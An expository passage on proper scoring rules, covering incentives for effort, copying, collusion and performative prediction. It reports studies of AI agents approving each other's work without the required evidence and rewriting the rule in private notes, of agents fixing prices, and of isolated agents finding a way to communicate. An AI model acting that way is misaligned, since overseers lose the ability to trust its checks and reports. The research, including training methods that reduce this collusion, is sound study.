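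Each bucket must be a single unbroken range. Suppose the only answers are "confident", for beliefs below 0.25 or above 0.75, and "unsure" for the rest. The expected score of each answer is a linear function of the belief p. If "confident" scores at least as well as "unsure" at 0.1 and at 0.9, it also does so at every belief in between, so no payments can make "unsure" strictly better only in the middle.

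With more than two outcomes, the restrictions are tighter. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) describes such reports as answers to a multiple-choice question, an idea it credits to Lambert and Shoham. It proves that a scoring rule can reward honest answers exactly when the sets of beliefs matching each answer form a power diagram, a map in which every point belongs to its nearest centre after distances are adjusted to give some centres larger regions. The question "Which of sun, rain and snow is most likely?" meets this condition, but *Power Diagram Detection with Applications to Information Elicitation* (2017) gives another way of dividing beliefs about the same three outcomes that does not.

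### Rounding reports before scoring them

An experimenter might prefer to round each report to a standard value and score the rounded value with an ordinary proper rule. Under the quadratic score, treating an agent's report as z when its belief is p lowers its expected score by (z − p)², so the agent does best when z is the available value nearest to p. Rounding to the nearest tenth gives an honest agent that value and lowers its expected score by at most 0.0025 points.

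With other buckets, an agent can score best by naming a bucket that doesn't contain its belief. Suppose the experimenter keeps the boundaries at 0.25 and 0.75 and scores each bucket at its midpoint: 0.125, 0.5 or 0.875. Under the quadratic score, an agent with a belief of 0.7 names the top bucket, because 0.7 is closer to 0.875 than to 0.5, although the belief lies in the middle bucket. For agents to name the bucket that contains their belief, the boundaries would have to be at 0.3125 and 0.6875. The right boundaries also depend on the scoring rule. Between scored values of 0.1 and 0.5, the boundary is 0.30 under the quadratic score and about 0.27 under the logarithmic score.

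### V-shaped rules

With a single threshold, the curve of honest expected scores is two straight lines that meet at the threshold. At a threshold of one half, this is the zero-one score, which gives 1 for being on the correct side. An honest agent's expected score is then the larger of p and 1 − p, which forms a V with its lowest point at 0.5. Rules of this form are called V-shaped, though the V may be tilted for other thresholds.

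According to *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023), Schervish showed in 1989 that, apart from technical exceptions, every proper rule for a yes-or-no event is a weighted mix of threshold scores. If the weight is positive almost everywhere between 0 and 1, the rule is strictly proper. The quadratic score corresponds to offering equal numbers of tickets at every price. With a density of 2, an agent that buys all the tickets priced below r gains 2r − r² if the event happens and loses r² if it doesn't. Adding 1 in the second case gives the quadratic score, which is 1 − (1 − r)² if the event happens and 1 − r² if it doesn't. The logarithmic score has a density of 1/[t(1 − t)], which grows without limit near 0 and 1, so it is much more sensitive to small probabilities.

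A bucketed report therefore puts all the weight on a few thresholds. In *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization*, Mohri, Sanford and colleagues (2026) instead use a grid of evenly spaced thresholds to stand in for every bounded proper rule at once. They also note Kleinberg and co-authors' finding that the decomposition fails with four or more outcomes.

### The strongest incentive to gather information

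A proper rule makes an agent report what it believes, but it may not make the agent learn more first. In *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, Li, Hartline and colleagues (2022) ask which rule gives the agent the strongest reason to learn more. They were motivated by peer grading, where students need a reason to read each other's work carefully. In their model, the agent starts with a prior belief that the experimenter also knows. It can make an effort, which gives it a more informed belief, or do nothing. Scores must lie between 0 and 1, because otherwise the experimenter could strengthen the incentive without limit by scaling them up.

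The best rule is V-shaped, with its lowest point at the prior. The agent's gain from effort is the average height of the curve G at its new beliefs, minus the height at the prior. Because G bulges downwards, straight lines from its point at the prior to its two ends lie on or above it. Replacing G with these lines can only raise the expected score at the new beliefs, leaves it unchanged at the prior, and keeps the payments within bounds.

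Suppose the prior is 0.5 and research will move the agent's belief to 0.25 or 0.75 with equal chance. Under the quadratic score, research raises the agent's expected score by 0.0625 points. Under the V-shaped rule, it raises the expected score by 0.25 points, because the agent's chance of being right rises from 0.5 to 0.75. If the effort of researching is equivalent to losing 0.1 points, research is worthwhile only under the V-shaped rule.

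The position of the threshold matters as much as the shape. For an event with a prior of 0.2, the rule can pay as follows:

| Answer | If the event happens | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Higher than 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| Lower than 0.2 | 0 | 0.25 |

Research that is equally likely to move the agent's belief to 0 or 0.4 raises the expected score from 0.20 to 0.325. With a threshold at one half, the same research would be worthless, because the agent would say "no" whatever it found. With the quadratic score, the research would raise the expected score by 0.04.

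The experimenter needs only the prior to set up the rule, not a list of what the agent might discover. If she doesn't know the prior, the quadratic score is a reasonable choice. When the best rule would make effort worth c points, the quadratic score makes it worth at least c². Li and colleagues prove that no single rule can guarantee more than 32c² for all priors. The factor of 32 is large, so these bounds give weak reassurance about any particular experiment.

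The drawback of the V-shaped rule is that the agent reports only whether its belief is above or below the prior. *ElicitationGPT* (2024) treats a report of the prior itself as a third answer, "I don't know". An experimenter who wants the exact probability can mix in a strictly proper rule. A mixture of nine tenths V-shaped rule and one tenth quadratic score still makes the research in the first example worth 0.231 points, and the agent's best report is then its exact belief.

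An experimenter can also strengthen the incentive by asking several questions and letting the agent choose which one counts. Suppose an agent faces ten yes-or-no questions with a prior of 0.5 each, and studying the material reveals each answer with a probability of one tenth. Averaged over the ten questions, the V-shaped score rises only from 0.50 to 0.55. If the agent chooses the question after studying, it will know at least one answer 65% of the time, and its expected score rises to 0.83. Li and colleagues prove that letting the agent choose can be better than averaging by a factor that grows with the number of questions. However, the experimenter has to collect the other nine reports without rewarding them.

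### Research in small steps, and risk aversion

The V-shaped rule is best when effort is all or nothing. Noarov (2020), in *Will it Rain Tomorrow?*, describes work with Neyman and Weinberg on an expert who can keep buying evidence. The expert forecasts a biased coin and may first flip it as often as they like, at a cost of c per flip. After n flips, one more raises the expected score by about p(1 − p) · G″(p)/(2n²), where G″ is the curvature of G and equals the density of tickets at p. The expert stops when this falls to c, which gives

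n ≈ √[p(1 − p) · G″(p)/(2c)]

Under the quadratic score, G″ is 2, so the expert flips a fair coin about 50 times when each flip costs 0.0001 points. A V-shaped rule has no curvature away from its threshold, so an expert who looks only one flip ahead stops once the estimate is near 0.7 and a single flip cannot move it across 0.5. The best rule in this model is smooth and strictly proper. An experimenter should therefore use a V-shaped rule to get agents to do one piece of research, and a curved rule to get them to keep refining an estimate.

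Risk aversion is another reason to use two buckets. Suppose again that an agent's satisfaction grows with the square root of its payment. Under the three-bucket rule, the agent then values the certain payment of 0.75 at 0.866, so it answers "likely" only if its belief exceeds 0.866. With two buckets divided at one half, both answers offer the same two possible payments, so any agent that prefers more money to less picks the answer more likely to earn the larger payment.

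In *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, Liu and Saona (2026) study agents with exponential utility, a standard form of risk aversion. They prove that, leaving aside reports of exactly 0 or 1, the only rules that stay proper for every degree of risk aversion are the two-bucket rule at one half and rules that ignore the report. If the experimenter knows how risk-averse the agent is, a V-shaped form with its turning point at the prior still gives the strongest incentive for research, but she has to adjust the payments.

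### Pass marks

With a pass mark, the reward depends only on whether the total score reaches a threshold. Suppose an agent answers ten questions under the quadratic rule and receives $100 if its total reaches 8. It has one question left, knows its total so far, and has a belief of 0.7 on the last question. An honest report will add 0.91 or 0.51 to its total, depending on the outcome.

| Total after nine questions | Chance of passing if honest | Best report | Chance with best report |
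|---|---|---|---|
| 6.90 | 0% | any | 0% |
| 7.05 | 0% | 0.8 | 70% |
| 7.30 | 70% | 0.5 | 100% |
| 8.00 | 100% | any | 100% |

With a total of 7.05, the agent needs 0.95 points and gambles by exaggerating, much as forecasters do when competing for prizes. At 7.30, it needs only 0.70 and can secure that by reporting 0.5, which always earns 0.75. At 8.00 it has already passed, and at 6.90 it can't pass, so it has no reason to think about the question in either case. Scoring each question with a strictly proper rule doesn't prevent this, because the agent wants to pass rather than maximise its total.

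Pass marks can still motivate effort well. In *Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort*, Hartline, Shan and colleagues (2022) consider an instructor who sets a student several tasks and can award a total score of at most 1. They compare a threshold rule, which gives the full score above a certain mark and zero below it, with a rule that adds up a separate score for each task and clamps the total to the allowed range. The better of the two always achieves at least a fixed fraction of what the best possible rule would. The clamped sum does well when the student is likely to succeed at many tasks, which makes the total predictable, and the threshold rule does well otherwise. In their main model, though, effort on a task reveals either the answer with certainty or nothing, which leaves out the in-between beliefs that the agent in the table misreports.

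The experimenter can keep a single prize and remove the distortion by drawing the pass mark at random after the agent has reported, with every value between 0 and 10 equally likely. An agent with a total of 7.9 then passes 79% of the time, and each additional 0.1 points raises its chance by one percentage point, whatever its total. The agent does best by maximising its expected total, so it reports honestly. As in Witkowski and colleagues' lottery, the single prize also makes risk aversion irrelevant. Liu and Saona cite earlier work by Lambert showing that randomising over fixed prizes can elicit exact probabilities from agents with a broad range of attitudes to risk. Each agent's chance depends only on its own total, unlike in a lottery for one shared prize.

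### Where buckets create conflict

When the experimenter buckets independent scores, no agent can gain from another's failure. Suppose she pays $10 for a score of at least 0.9 and $5 for one of at least 0.7. Agents A, B and C score 0.99, 0.91 and 0.75, so they receive $10, $10 and $5. If A helps C reach 0.99, C receives $10 and the others' payments stay the same.

Buckets on relative scores behave differently. Suppose the experimenter pays $10 for a relative score of at least 0.10, $5 for a score from 0 up to 0.10, and nothing for a negative score.

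| C's own score | A's relative score and payment | B's relative score and payment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.160, $10 | 0.040, $5 |
| 0.85 | 0.110, $10 | −0.010, $0 |
| 0.88 | 0.095, $5 | −0.025, $0 |

C's first improvement costs B $5 and A nothing. The second is less than a third as large, but it costs A $5 and B nothing. An agent in the middle of a bucket can help a rival a little without losing money, while an agent just above an edge has a strong reason to refuse.

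Bucketing doesn't reduce the conflict on average. Suppose A's score is equally likely to be anywhere in a bucket 0.10 wide, and falling into the next bucket costs A $5. If a rival's progress lowers A's relative score by 0.05, A crosses the edge half the time, for an expected loss of $2.50. With a smooth payment of $50 per point, A would lose the same $2.50 every time. With bucketing, agents who can see the scores know exactly when sabotage is worthwhile and against whom.

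Bucketing ranks has the same effect. If the top ten of 40 agents each receive a prize, the tenth and eleventh are in direct conflict, however small the gap between them, while the first and fortieth may have nothing at stake. The experimenter can avoid this by setting a qualifying score in advance, for example the score reached by a quarter of the agents in an earlier experiment. The number of prizes will then vary, and she has to budget for all 40 agents earning one.

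## Sharing information, copying and collusion

Scoring each agent independently removes the reward for harming other agents, but it also gives agents no reason to share evidence if sharing takes any effort. This hardly matters if the experimenter wants separate opinions. But when each agent holds a different piece of the evidence, no agent can find the answer alone, and the experiment can fail if they don't share.

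### Silence on forecasting websites

In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) checked how often the ten highest-ranked forecasters on Metaculus left comments explaining their forecasts. One commented on 60% of the questions they had forecast. The other nine commented on between 0.7% and 21% of theirs, and the median of all ten was 9%. A forecaster in the top ten admitted to commenting less over time, especially in tournaments with prize money, after realising that it was better not to share.

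Sempere and Lawsen blame scores that compare forecasters with each other, and that admission supports their view. The low percentages are weaker evidence because there is no comparison group. Comments take effort to write, so forecasters scored independently might have written just as few.

The two kinds of score differ more clearly in whether they reward deception. An agent with an independent score gains nothing by misleading others, but a trader in a betting market can profit from it. In 2017 an unknown group called Delphi Analytica published a poll that put the musician Kid Rock ahead of Senator Debbie Stabenow, by 30% to 26%. On the betting site PredictIt, the price of a bet on her re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 before closing at 70. Anyone who knew the poll was coming could have profited from the fall, although a political scientist who looked into the case thought the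 poll was probably meant mainly as a prank.

Forecasters find it harder to mislead others when their forecasts are visible, because others will notice if a misleading comment contradicts the commenter's own forecast. A developer at Cultivate Labs, which builds forecasting platforms, made this point in reply to an earlier forum version of Lawsen and Sempere's analysis. However, visible forecasts are also easy to copy.

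### Why copying pays

Copying need not be dishonest. Suppose B knows nothing about an event and assigns it a probability of 0.5, then sees that A, who is usually well informed, has reported 0.9. B's belief should move to about 0.9, and under a strictly proper rule B maximizes its expected score by reporting its new belief. Its expected quadratic score rises from 0.75 to 0.91, even though B has done no research.

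The experimenter then has two reports but only one agent's evidence. This matters if she wants to average the reports, because averaging works by cancelling out separate errors. Let σ be the typical error of one report, n the number of agents, and ρ the correlation between any two agents' errors:

Typical error of the average = σ · √[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

With nine agents and a typical error of 0.12 each, the average has an error of 0.04 if the agents' errors are independent. If they all copy one agent, the error stays at 0.12. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, it is 0.089, and adding more agents cannot bring it below about 0.085.

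Relative scores don't discourage copying either. Sempere and Lawsen prove that a forecaster who knows nothing about a question should still submit the average of the others' forecasts. Suppose A, B and C report 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, and a fourth agent, D, copies their average of 0.7. If the event happens, D scores 0.91 and the others average 0.883. If it doesn't, D scores 0.51 and the others average 0.483. D's relative score is +0.027 either way. Under the quadratic rule, the profit is always the variance of the copied reports:

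Score of the average report − average score = average of (rⱼ − average report)²

The experimenter can remove this profit by subtracting the score of the others' average report instead of the average of their scores. D then earns exactly 0. The Cultivate Labs developer argued that copying the crowd is pointless because not forecasting earns just as much. That is true of this version but not of the ordinary relative score. However, with three or more agents, this version's scores add up to less than zero whenever the agents disagree.

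Metaculus used to have a points system that rewarded making many forecasts, so forecasters could rank highly by copying the community's median forecast. Sempere and Lawsen write that one of them, who ranked in the top 50, thought that someone who did this on every question could reach the top 100 within a few months. At least one forecaster in the top ten had done worse per question than the community forecast. Copying also makes the community forecast slow to react to news, because people who copy rarely come back to update their forecasts. Sempere and Lawsen worry less about newcomers who start from the community forecast and adjust it a little, since their adjustments may improve it and they get a lot of practice.

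Metaculus now hides the community forecast at the start of many tournament questions. It can also give this hidden period extra weight when it calculates coverage, the share of a question's lifetime during which a forecaster had a forecast in place. Suppose a question is open for 100 days, the first ten are hidden, and the hidden period counts for half of the coverage. Each hidden day is worth 5% and each later day about 0.56%, so a forecaster who waits to see the community forecast can't get more than 50% coverage.

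When an experiment includes a discussion, the experimenter can ask each agent for a private report before it and another after it, and score both. The first reports are free of copying, and the second reports can use whatever the agents have told each other.

This won't make the agents' errors independent if they all run on the same model. In *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, 30 agents started work on a computer game at the same moment, and 18 of them gave their part of the project the same name.

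### Paying agents to share

One way to encourage sharing is to score the whole group, as described earlier. The forum post that preceded Sempere and Lawsen's paper also suggests separating the agents that gather evidence from those that make forecasts. Because the forecasters don't compete with the gatherers, they can say whose evidence helped them without benefiting a rival.

Another approach is to reward improvements to a public forecast. Under Robin Hanson's market scoring rule, which Chun and Shachter describe, agents report in turn, and each receives the score of its own report minus the score of the one before. Suppose the forecast starts at 0.5, A moves it to 0.9, and the event happens. A scores 0.99 − 0.75 = 0.24. B no longer gains by copying A, since repeating 0.9 scores 0. But B now has a reason to want A to be wrong, because if A had reported 0.3, B would have scored 0.48 for the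 same report of 0.9.

Agents may also fail to share evidence for reasons other than their scores. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, for example in hiring. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, while facts known to only one agent pointed to the right one. A single agent with all the facts nearly always chose correctly, but groups running Mythos 5 did so about 85% of the time and groups running other Claude models 17–36% of the time. Human groups behave similarly, tending to discuss what everyone already knows.

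*Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains models to share information. Its method, CoSIR, uses a task in which a program can calculate the value of each message. A team of two to four agents must choose the best of four options. Each option is rated −1, 0 or +1 on five attributes, and the option with the highest total is the best. Each agent sees only part of the table of ratings.

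The program works out how likely each option is to be the best, given the ratings that an agent has seen or heard. It does this by counting the complete tables that would fit. The agent's surprisal is −log₂ of the probability of the correct option, which is a logarithmic score with the sign reversed. The team's surprisal is the sum over all agents, and the reward for sharing starts from this difference:

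Value of a message = team surprisal before it − team surprisal after it

Suppose A states a rating that raises the probability of the correct option from 1/4 to 1/2 for both B and C. Each listener's surprisal falls from 2 bits to 1, so the message is worth 2 bits in total. In effect, A receives the improvement in its listeners' scores. A shared score would also include this improvement, but combined with the effects of everything else the team did.

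An agent could try to exploit this reward by inventing a rating that happens to point to the correct option. A statement therefore earns a positive reward only if it is true and the agent has seen or heard it, and made-up statements are penalized. Every statement also carries a small deduction to discourage repetition. There is no further deduction for a true statement that temporarily misleads teammates, such as the one bad rating of the best option.

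Chen and colleagues add separate rewards for asking questions and for using the answers. The program scores a request by what a truthful answer would be worth, whether or not anyone gives one. Each agent also privately names an option and adds up the ratings it knows. Its score for this is the probability that its option is the best, given its own information, plus the proportion of totals it calculated correctly. An agent whose teammates withheld information therefore doesn't lose points for a choice that was sensible given what it knew.

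They trained three small open models, with each model playing all the agents in a team, and tested them on seven collaboration tasks not used in training. Two of the comparison methods, Theory of Mind and TalkHier, add reasoning or revision steps without training the model. Another, Outcome-RL, uses the same training environment but rewards only the team's final result. The table shows average scores over the seven tasks, on a scale from 0 to 100.

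| Method | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 50.4 | 47.6 | 29.7 |
| Theory of Mind | 50.6 | 45.6 | 26.9 |
| TalkHier | 52.1 | 46.0 | 29.1 |
| Outcome-RL | 52.0 | 47.8 | 30.2 |
| CoSIR | **54.9** | **51.1** | **33.7** |

CoSIR improved all three models by about four points, while rewarding only the team's result barely helped the two smaller ones. Some individual gains were too small to mean much, such as Qwen3-4B's rise from 57.5 to 57.9 on a task that required combining facts from different documents. The main comparison also doesn't include rewarding each agent only for its own final answer, so it doesn't show how much agents would learn to share under independent scores.

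The trained agents disclosed more. On a task like Anthropic's, the share of private facts they mentioned rose from 68.5% to 74.3% for Qwen3-8B and from 9.9% to 15.3% for Gemma. In a separate review of failures on three of the tasks, the share of conversations in which agents ignored their teammates' input fell from 26.3% to 22.8%, but the rate of withholding information hardly changed (18.5% before and 18.7% after).

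Calculating these rewards requires a program with a record of every fact and which agent holds it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an open-ended task would need another way to value a message.

### How agents with different beliefs can collude

Agents that can talk to each other can also agree on what to report. Suppose A believes that an event has a probability of 0.4, and B believes it is 0.8. Each receives its own quadratic score. If they both report 0.6 instead of their beliefs, their total rises by 0.08 whatever happens:

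| Reports | Total if the event happens | Total if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| A reports 0.4, B reports 0.8 | 0.64 + 0.96 = 1.60 | 0.84 + 0.36 = 1.20 |
| Both report 0.6 | 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68 | 0.64 + 0.64 = 1.28 |

The gain arises for the same reason that D gained from copying. The average report scores better than the individual reports do on average, by a margin equal to the variance of the reports, here 0.04, and now two agents each submit the average report.

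A and B have to share the proceeds to make sure that both benefit. If the event happens, A gives B 0.16, which leaves A with 0.68 and B with 1.00. If it doesn't, B gives A 0.24, which leaves A with 0.88 and B with 0.40. Whatever the outcome, each has exactly 0.04 more than honest reporting would have earned, so neither takes any risk.

Without such payments, neither agent has an incentive to keep the agreement, because each expects, by its own belief, to lose 0.04 by reporting 0.6. Even with the payments fixed in advance, each would expect to gain 0.04 by secretly reporting honestly. This kind of collusion therefore needs either a single owner who collects both rewards, or both a way to transfer rewards and a way to check what the other agent reported.

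Chun and Shachter prove that agents who disagree can do this under any strictly proper rule for a yes-or-no event. Recall that G(p) is the score that an honest agent with belief p expects. From the formulas for S in terms of G, the difference between an agent's score if the event happens and its score if it doesn't is

S(r, 1) − S(r, 0) = G′(r)

The agents all report the same q, chosen so that G′(q) equals the average of G′ over their beliefs. Their total score then differs between the two outcomes by the same amount as under honest reporting, so they gain equally in both. The gain is positive because G is strictly convex. With the quadratic score, q is the ordinary average of the beliefs. With the logarithmic score, A and B would both report 0.62 and raise their total score by 0.18.

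Under the quadratic rule, the gain from collusion grows with the square of the disagreement. Two agents with beliefs of 0.4 and 0.6 gain 0.02 by both reporting 0.5. With beliefs of 0.2 and 0.8, they are three times as far apart and gain nine times as much, 0.18.

Agents may collude without knowing it. Chun and Shachter describe a website that collects forecasts from its users, submits the average forecast on behalf of every user, and pays each user what their own forecast would have earned. The website makes a guaranteed profit without needing any information about the event. In an experiment with AI models, a developer who enters several agents could do this with a few lines of code.

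An experimenter who uses the quadratic score and needs only the average forecast still gets it, since A and B average 0.6 in either case, but she pays more for it. If she also wants to know how uncertain the answer is, the identical reports will mislead her, because A and B appear to agree when their opinions differ widely.

### Why a coalition of everyone can't profit under a zero-sum rule

Relative scores always add up to zero, so the agents cannot gain as a group if they all collude. A smaller coalition can still gain at the expense of the others. Suppose A and B again agree to report 0.6, and a third agent, C, does not join the agreement. A and B's independent scores rise by 0.08 in total, but their relative scores rise by only 0.04 in total, because part of each agent's gain counts against the other. C's relative score falls by 0.04.

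In general, suppose c of n agents collude and raise their total independent score by g. Their total relative score then rises by

g · (n − c)/(n − 1)

A larger coalition usually has a larger g but fewer outsiders to take points from. The table shows this for 40 agents under the quadratic score, with a variance of 0.04 among the coalition's beliefs.

| Agents in the coalition | Total gain, independent scores | Total gain, relative scores |
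|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| 30 | 1.20 | 0.31 |
| 40 | 1.60 | 0 |

Chun and Shachter prove that in a large group of similar agents, the most profitable coalition contains half of them under a zero-sum rule and all of them under independent scores. A zero-sum rule therefore protects the experimenter's budget, but not the agents who stay out of the coalition. They left open whether a strictly proper mechanism that resists collusion exists, but thought it unlikely. An experimenter can make collusion harder by keeping reports secret, blocking payments between agents, and giving only one reward to each owner.

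### Approving work without checking it

Collusion can also develop without an agreement. In *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026), two language-model agents work together for ten episodes. In each episode, both solve a task, exchange messages, and then accept or reject each other's work. The rules allow an agent to accept only if it has received the complete log of what the other did. In one version of the game, neither agent can send its complete log, because a log typically has 3,000 to 17,000 characters and each agent can send only about 1,000. An agent that follows the rules must therefore reject every time. Luo and colleagues call an episode collusive if both agents accept.

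After every episode, the game compares the verdicts with the truth. Both agents receive 10 points for each verdict that matched the actual quality of the work, regardless of whether the reviewer had any evidence. If the other agent's work is correct with probability p, an agent without the log expects its verdict to earn

Accept: 10 · p

Reject: 10 · (1 − p)

The untrained model, Qwen3.6-27B, solved 87% of its tasks, so accepting earned 8.7 points on average and rejecting earned 1.3. An agent that followed the rules was repeatedly told that its verdict was wrong.

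The points are proper, being a version of the zero-one score, and an agent that accepts is giving its best guess. But the experimenter wanted the agents to check the work, and they earn just as many points by guessing.

The agents also wrote a private note after each episode and kept it for later episodes. Luo and colleagues examined earlier runs of the game by Shi and colleagues, who designed it. In those runs, 98 of 100 agents running Qwen3.6 relaxed the rule in a note before they first accepted work without the log.

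An obvious remedy is to punish agents for accepting faulty work. Suppose a correct verdict earns 1 and a wrong one −1, with an additional penalty of λ for accepting work that is incorrect. Accepting without evidence is still the better choice on average if

λ < (4p − 2)/(1 − p)

At p = 0.87 the penalty would have to exceed 11, and at p = 0.99 it would have to exceed 196. The more reliable the agents are, the more it pays to skip the check. PROVE instead makes the training reward depend on whether the log arrived:

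| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Log received, work correct | +1 | −1 |
| Log received, work incorrect | −1 | +1 |
| Log not received | −1 | 0 |

Without the log, rejecting is better for any value of p. With the log, a correct verdict earns more than a rejection without evidence, so agents have a reason to obtain the log instead of rejecting everything. A program checks whether at least 99% of the log appears word for word in the messages, so agents can't get the reward by arguing for it.

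The same model solves tasks and reviews them, so training it only to review could make it worse at solving them. PROVE therefore also rewards each agent for solving its own task correctly. After four of the twelve rounds of training, a version without this reward solved 80.8% of its tasks, compared with 86.7% for the full method.

Luo and colleagues trained the model on 192 games of six episodes and tested it on ten new sequences of tasks, with ten episodes each. The agents still saw the original points and feedback during the games. In the version where the log could not get through, the results were:

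| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes in which both agents accepted | 65.0% | 1.0% |
| Verdicts that accepted work without the log | 72.5% | 5.5% |
| Tasks solved | 87.0% | 87.0% |

Because the trained agents rejected more, they were told more than three times as often as before training that a rejection was wrong. After this feedback, they wrote a note relaxing the rule in 32% of cases, down from 78%. When they wrote one, they accepted without the log in the next episode 9% of the time, down from 72%. When paired with an untrained partner, they still accepted without the log in only 8.5% of their verdicts.

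The fall to 1% comes from a game in which rejecting is always correct, so a model that rejected everything would do even better. The version where the log can get through is a harder test. In that version, the trained agents accepted 92.3% of the time once the complete log had arrived, about as often as before training, so they hadn't simply learned to reject. But acceptances without the complete log fell only from 47.5% to 33.0% of all verdicts. Some of these followed a log that had arrived in a slightly different format. With a more lenient check, acceptances without the log fell from 35.0% to 21.0%.

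The experiments also compare PROVE with untrained models, not with a model trained on the original points, so they don't measure how much of the improvement comes from the evidence-based reward and how much from training on the game at all. The argument that training on the original points would encourage collusion is convincing, but it rests on the calculation above and on how agents responded to feedback during the game.

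### Separate scores and joint action

Agents with separate rewards can still coordinate. Anthropic put between three and eight agents in a simulated market and had each maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public list. Each agent's profit depended on the others' prices, so their scores were not independent and they had a clear reason to cooperate.

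Agents may cooperate at the expense of their own scores. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with Redwood Research, describes OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation but found a way to communicate. Some of them risked failing their own tasks to gain information for the group.

One commentator hypothesizes that OpenAI had trained the model on a group reward. If an agent's failure helps its teammates more than it hurts the agent, such training reinforces the sacrifice, as a high "team spirit" setting would in OpenAI Five. The model might then keep the habit in a test that scores each agent separately. A rival explanation, which does not require a group reward, is that the agents had learned to follow instructions they found in their surroundings because doing so had usually led to a reward, and so they also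 followed instructions from other agents. Neither explanation is based on direct knowledge of how OpenAI trained the model.

If group rewards lead agents to give up some of their own score, they should give up more when the group stands to gain more. If agents are instead following instructions, they should give up more when other agents press them harder. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by varying the group's benefit and the pressure separately while leaving each agent's own score unchanged.

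## Predictions that influence the outcome, and the case for zero-sum scoring

The case for zero-sum scoring is strongest when someone acts on the agents' reports, because a report can then change the outcome it predicts.

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most work on scoring rules assumes that a forecast does not affect the outcome, and that McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956. The assumption often fails in practice. For example, a published inflation forecast changes what people buy, and so changes inflation. Researchers call a forecast that influences its own outcome a performative prediction.

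### Why accuracy rewards predictability

Suppose a forecaster publishes the probability r that a bank will fail. The forecast frightens depositors, so the actual probability becomes

f(r) = 0.36 + 0.4·r

A report of 0.6 is accurate once published, because f(0.6) = 0.6. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, call such a report a fixed point. Under the quadratic score, however, the forecaster does better by reporting 0.8:

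| Report | Actual probability afterwards | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.760 |
| 0.7 | 0.64 | 0.766 |
| 0.8 | 0.68 | **0.768** |
| 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.766 |

The bank is now more likely to fail, and the forecaster knows the forecast is wrong, because the actual probability will be 0.68. The incentive comes from the convex curve G, the score an honest agent expects. Under the quadratic rule, G is 0.75 for an event with probability one half and 1 for a certain event, so a forecaster gains by making the outcome more predictable.

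Setting the slope of the expected score to zero shows how far the best report is from the truth:

r − f(r) = f′(r) · G′(r)/G″(r)

Here f′ measures how strongly the report moves the outcome. In the example, the gap is 0.4 · 0.6/2 = 0.12. The experimenter can shrink it by choosing a rule for which G′/G″ is small. With G(p) = e^(10p), that ratio is 0.1 everywhere, so the gap falls to 0.04. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for yes-or-no questions, if the forecaster's influence is bounded, a rule can bring the best report as close to a fixed point as the experimenter likes. They also prove that this is impossible with more than two outcomes.

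The exponential rule has drawbacks even for yes-or-no questions. A correct and certain "yes" earns about 22,000 times as much as a correct and certain "no", so the forecaster would still prefer the bank to fail. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) shows that strictly proper rules can reward manipulation, and constructs a simple class of rules that removes this incentive in a model with audits.

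Sometimes no accurate forecast exists, because the forecast changes the outcome. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death exceeds 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. A forecast of 90% triggers the care, which lowers the risk to 20%, while a forecast of 20% leaves the risk at 90%. Under the quadratic rule, the best report is exactly 70%, which does not trigger the care and scores 0.87 on average. Any report that triggers the care scores less than 0.59 on average. The forecaster therefore maximises its score with a report that leaves these patients at a 90% risk of death.

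Training on historical data does not directly reward a model for influencing outcomes, because its predictions cannot change the past. Hudson lists several ways this behaviour could still arise. A model might search for the prediction with the highest expected score, or developers might keep the models that score best after deployment. A model might also learn to pursue accuracy while training on historical data, and continue to do so once it can influence events.

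### Asking about each action separately

A forecast usually affects the outcome by changing what people do. The decision maker can therefore ask for a separate forecast for each action she might take, for example a patient's risk of death with and without extra care. But she can check only the forecast for the action she takes, so an agent can lie about the others without being caught.

Othman and Sandholm showed the problem in 2010 with an example that Hudson repeats. A decision maker chooses between two actions. Action 1 gives the good outcome with probability 0.5, and action 2 with probability 0.25. She asks an agent for both probabilities, takes the action with the higher reported probability, and pays the agent the logarithmic score of its forecast for that action.

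If the agent is honest, she takes action 1, and the agent expects

0.5·ln 0.5 + 0.5·ln 0.5 = −0.693

If the agent claims that action 1 has a probability of only 0.2, she takes action 2. The agent's forecast for action 2 is honest, so it expects

0.25·ln 0.25 + 0.75·ln 0.75 = −0.562

The agent gains 0.131, and the decision maker's chance of the good outcome is halved. She never learns what action 1 would have done.

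Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule for a single agent solves this problem if the decision maker always takes the action that looks best. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so the experimenter doesn't have to build her preferences into it. In the example, symmetry gives G the same value at 0.25 and 0.75. Strict propriety makes G strictly convex, so G is lower between those points, and every symmetric strictly proper rule gives an honest agent a lower expected score for action 1 than for action 2.

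### Two agents and an optimistic decision maker

Hudson's solution is to use at least two agents and pay each the relative score on the action taken. If the decision maker takes action a, agent i receives

Sᵢ = s(own forecast for a) − average of s(other agents' forecasts for a)

where s is a symmetric, strictly proper rule. If all agents know the true probabilities and report them, every agent expects 0 whichever action she takes. A more predictable outcome raises all their scores equally, so the gain cancels out.

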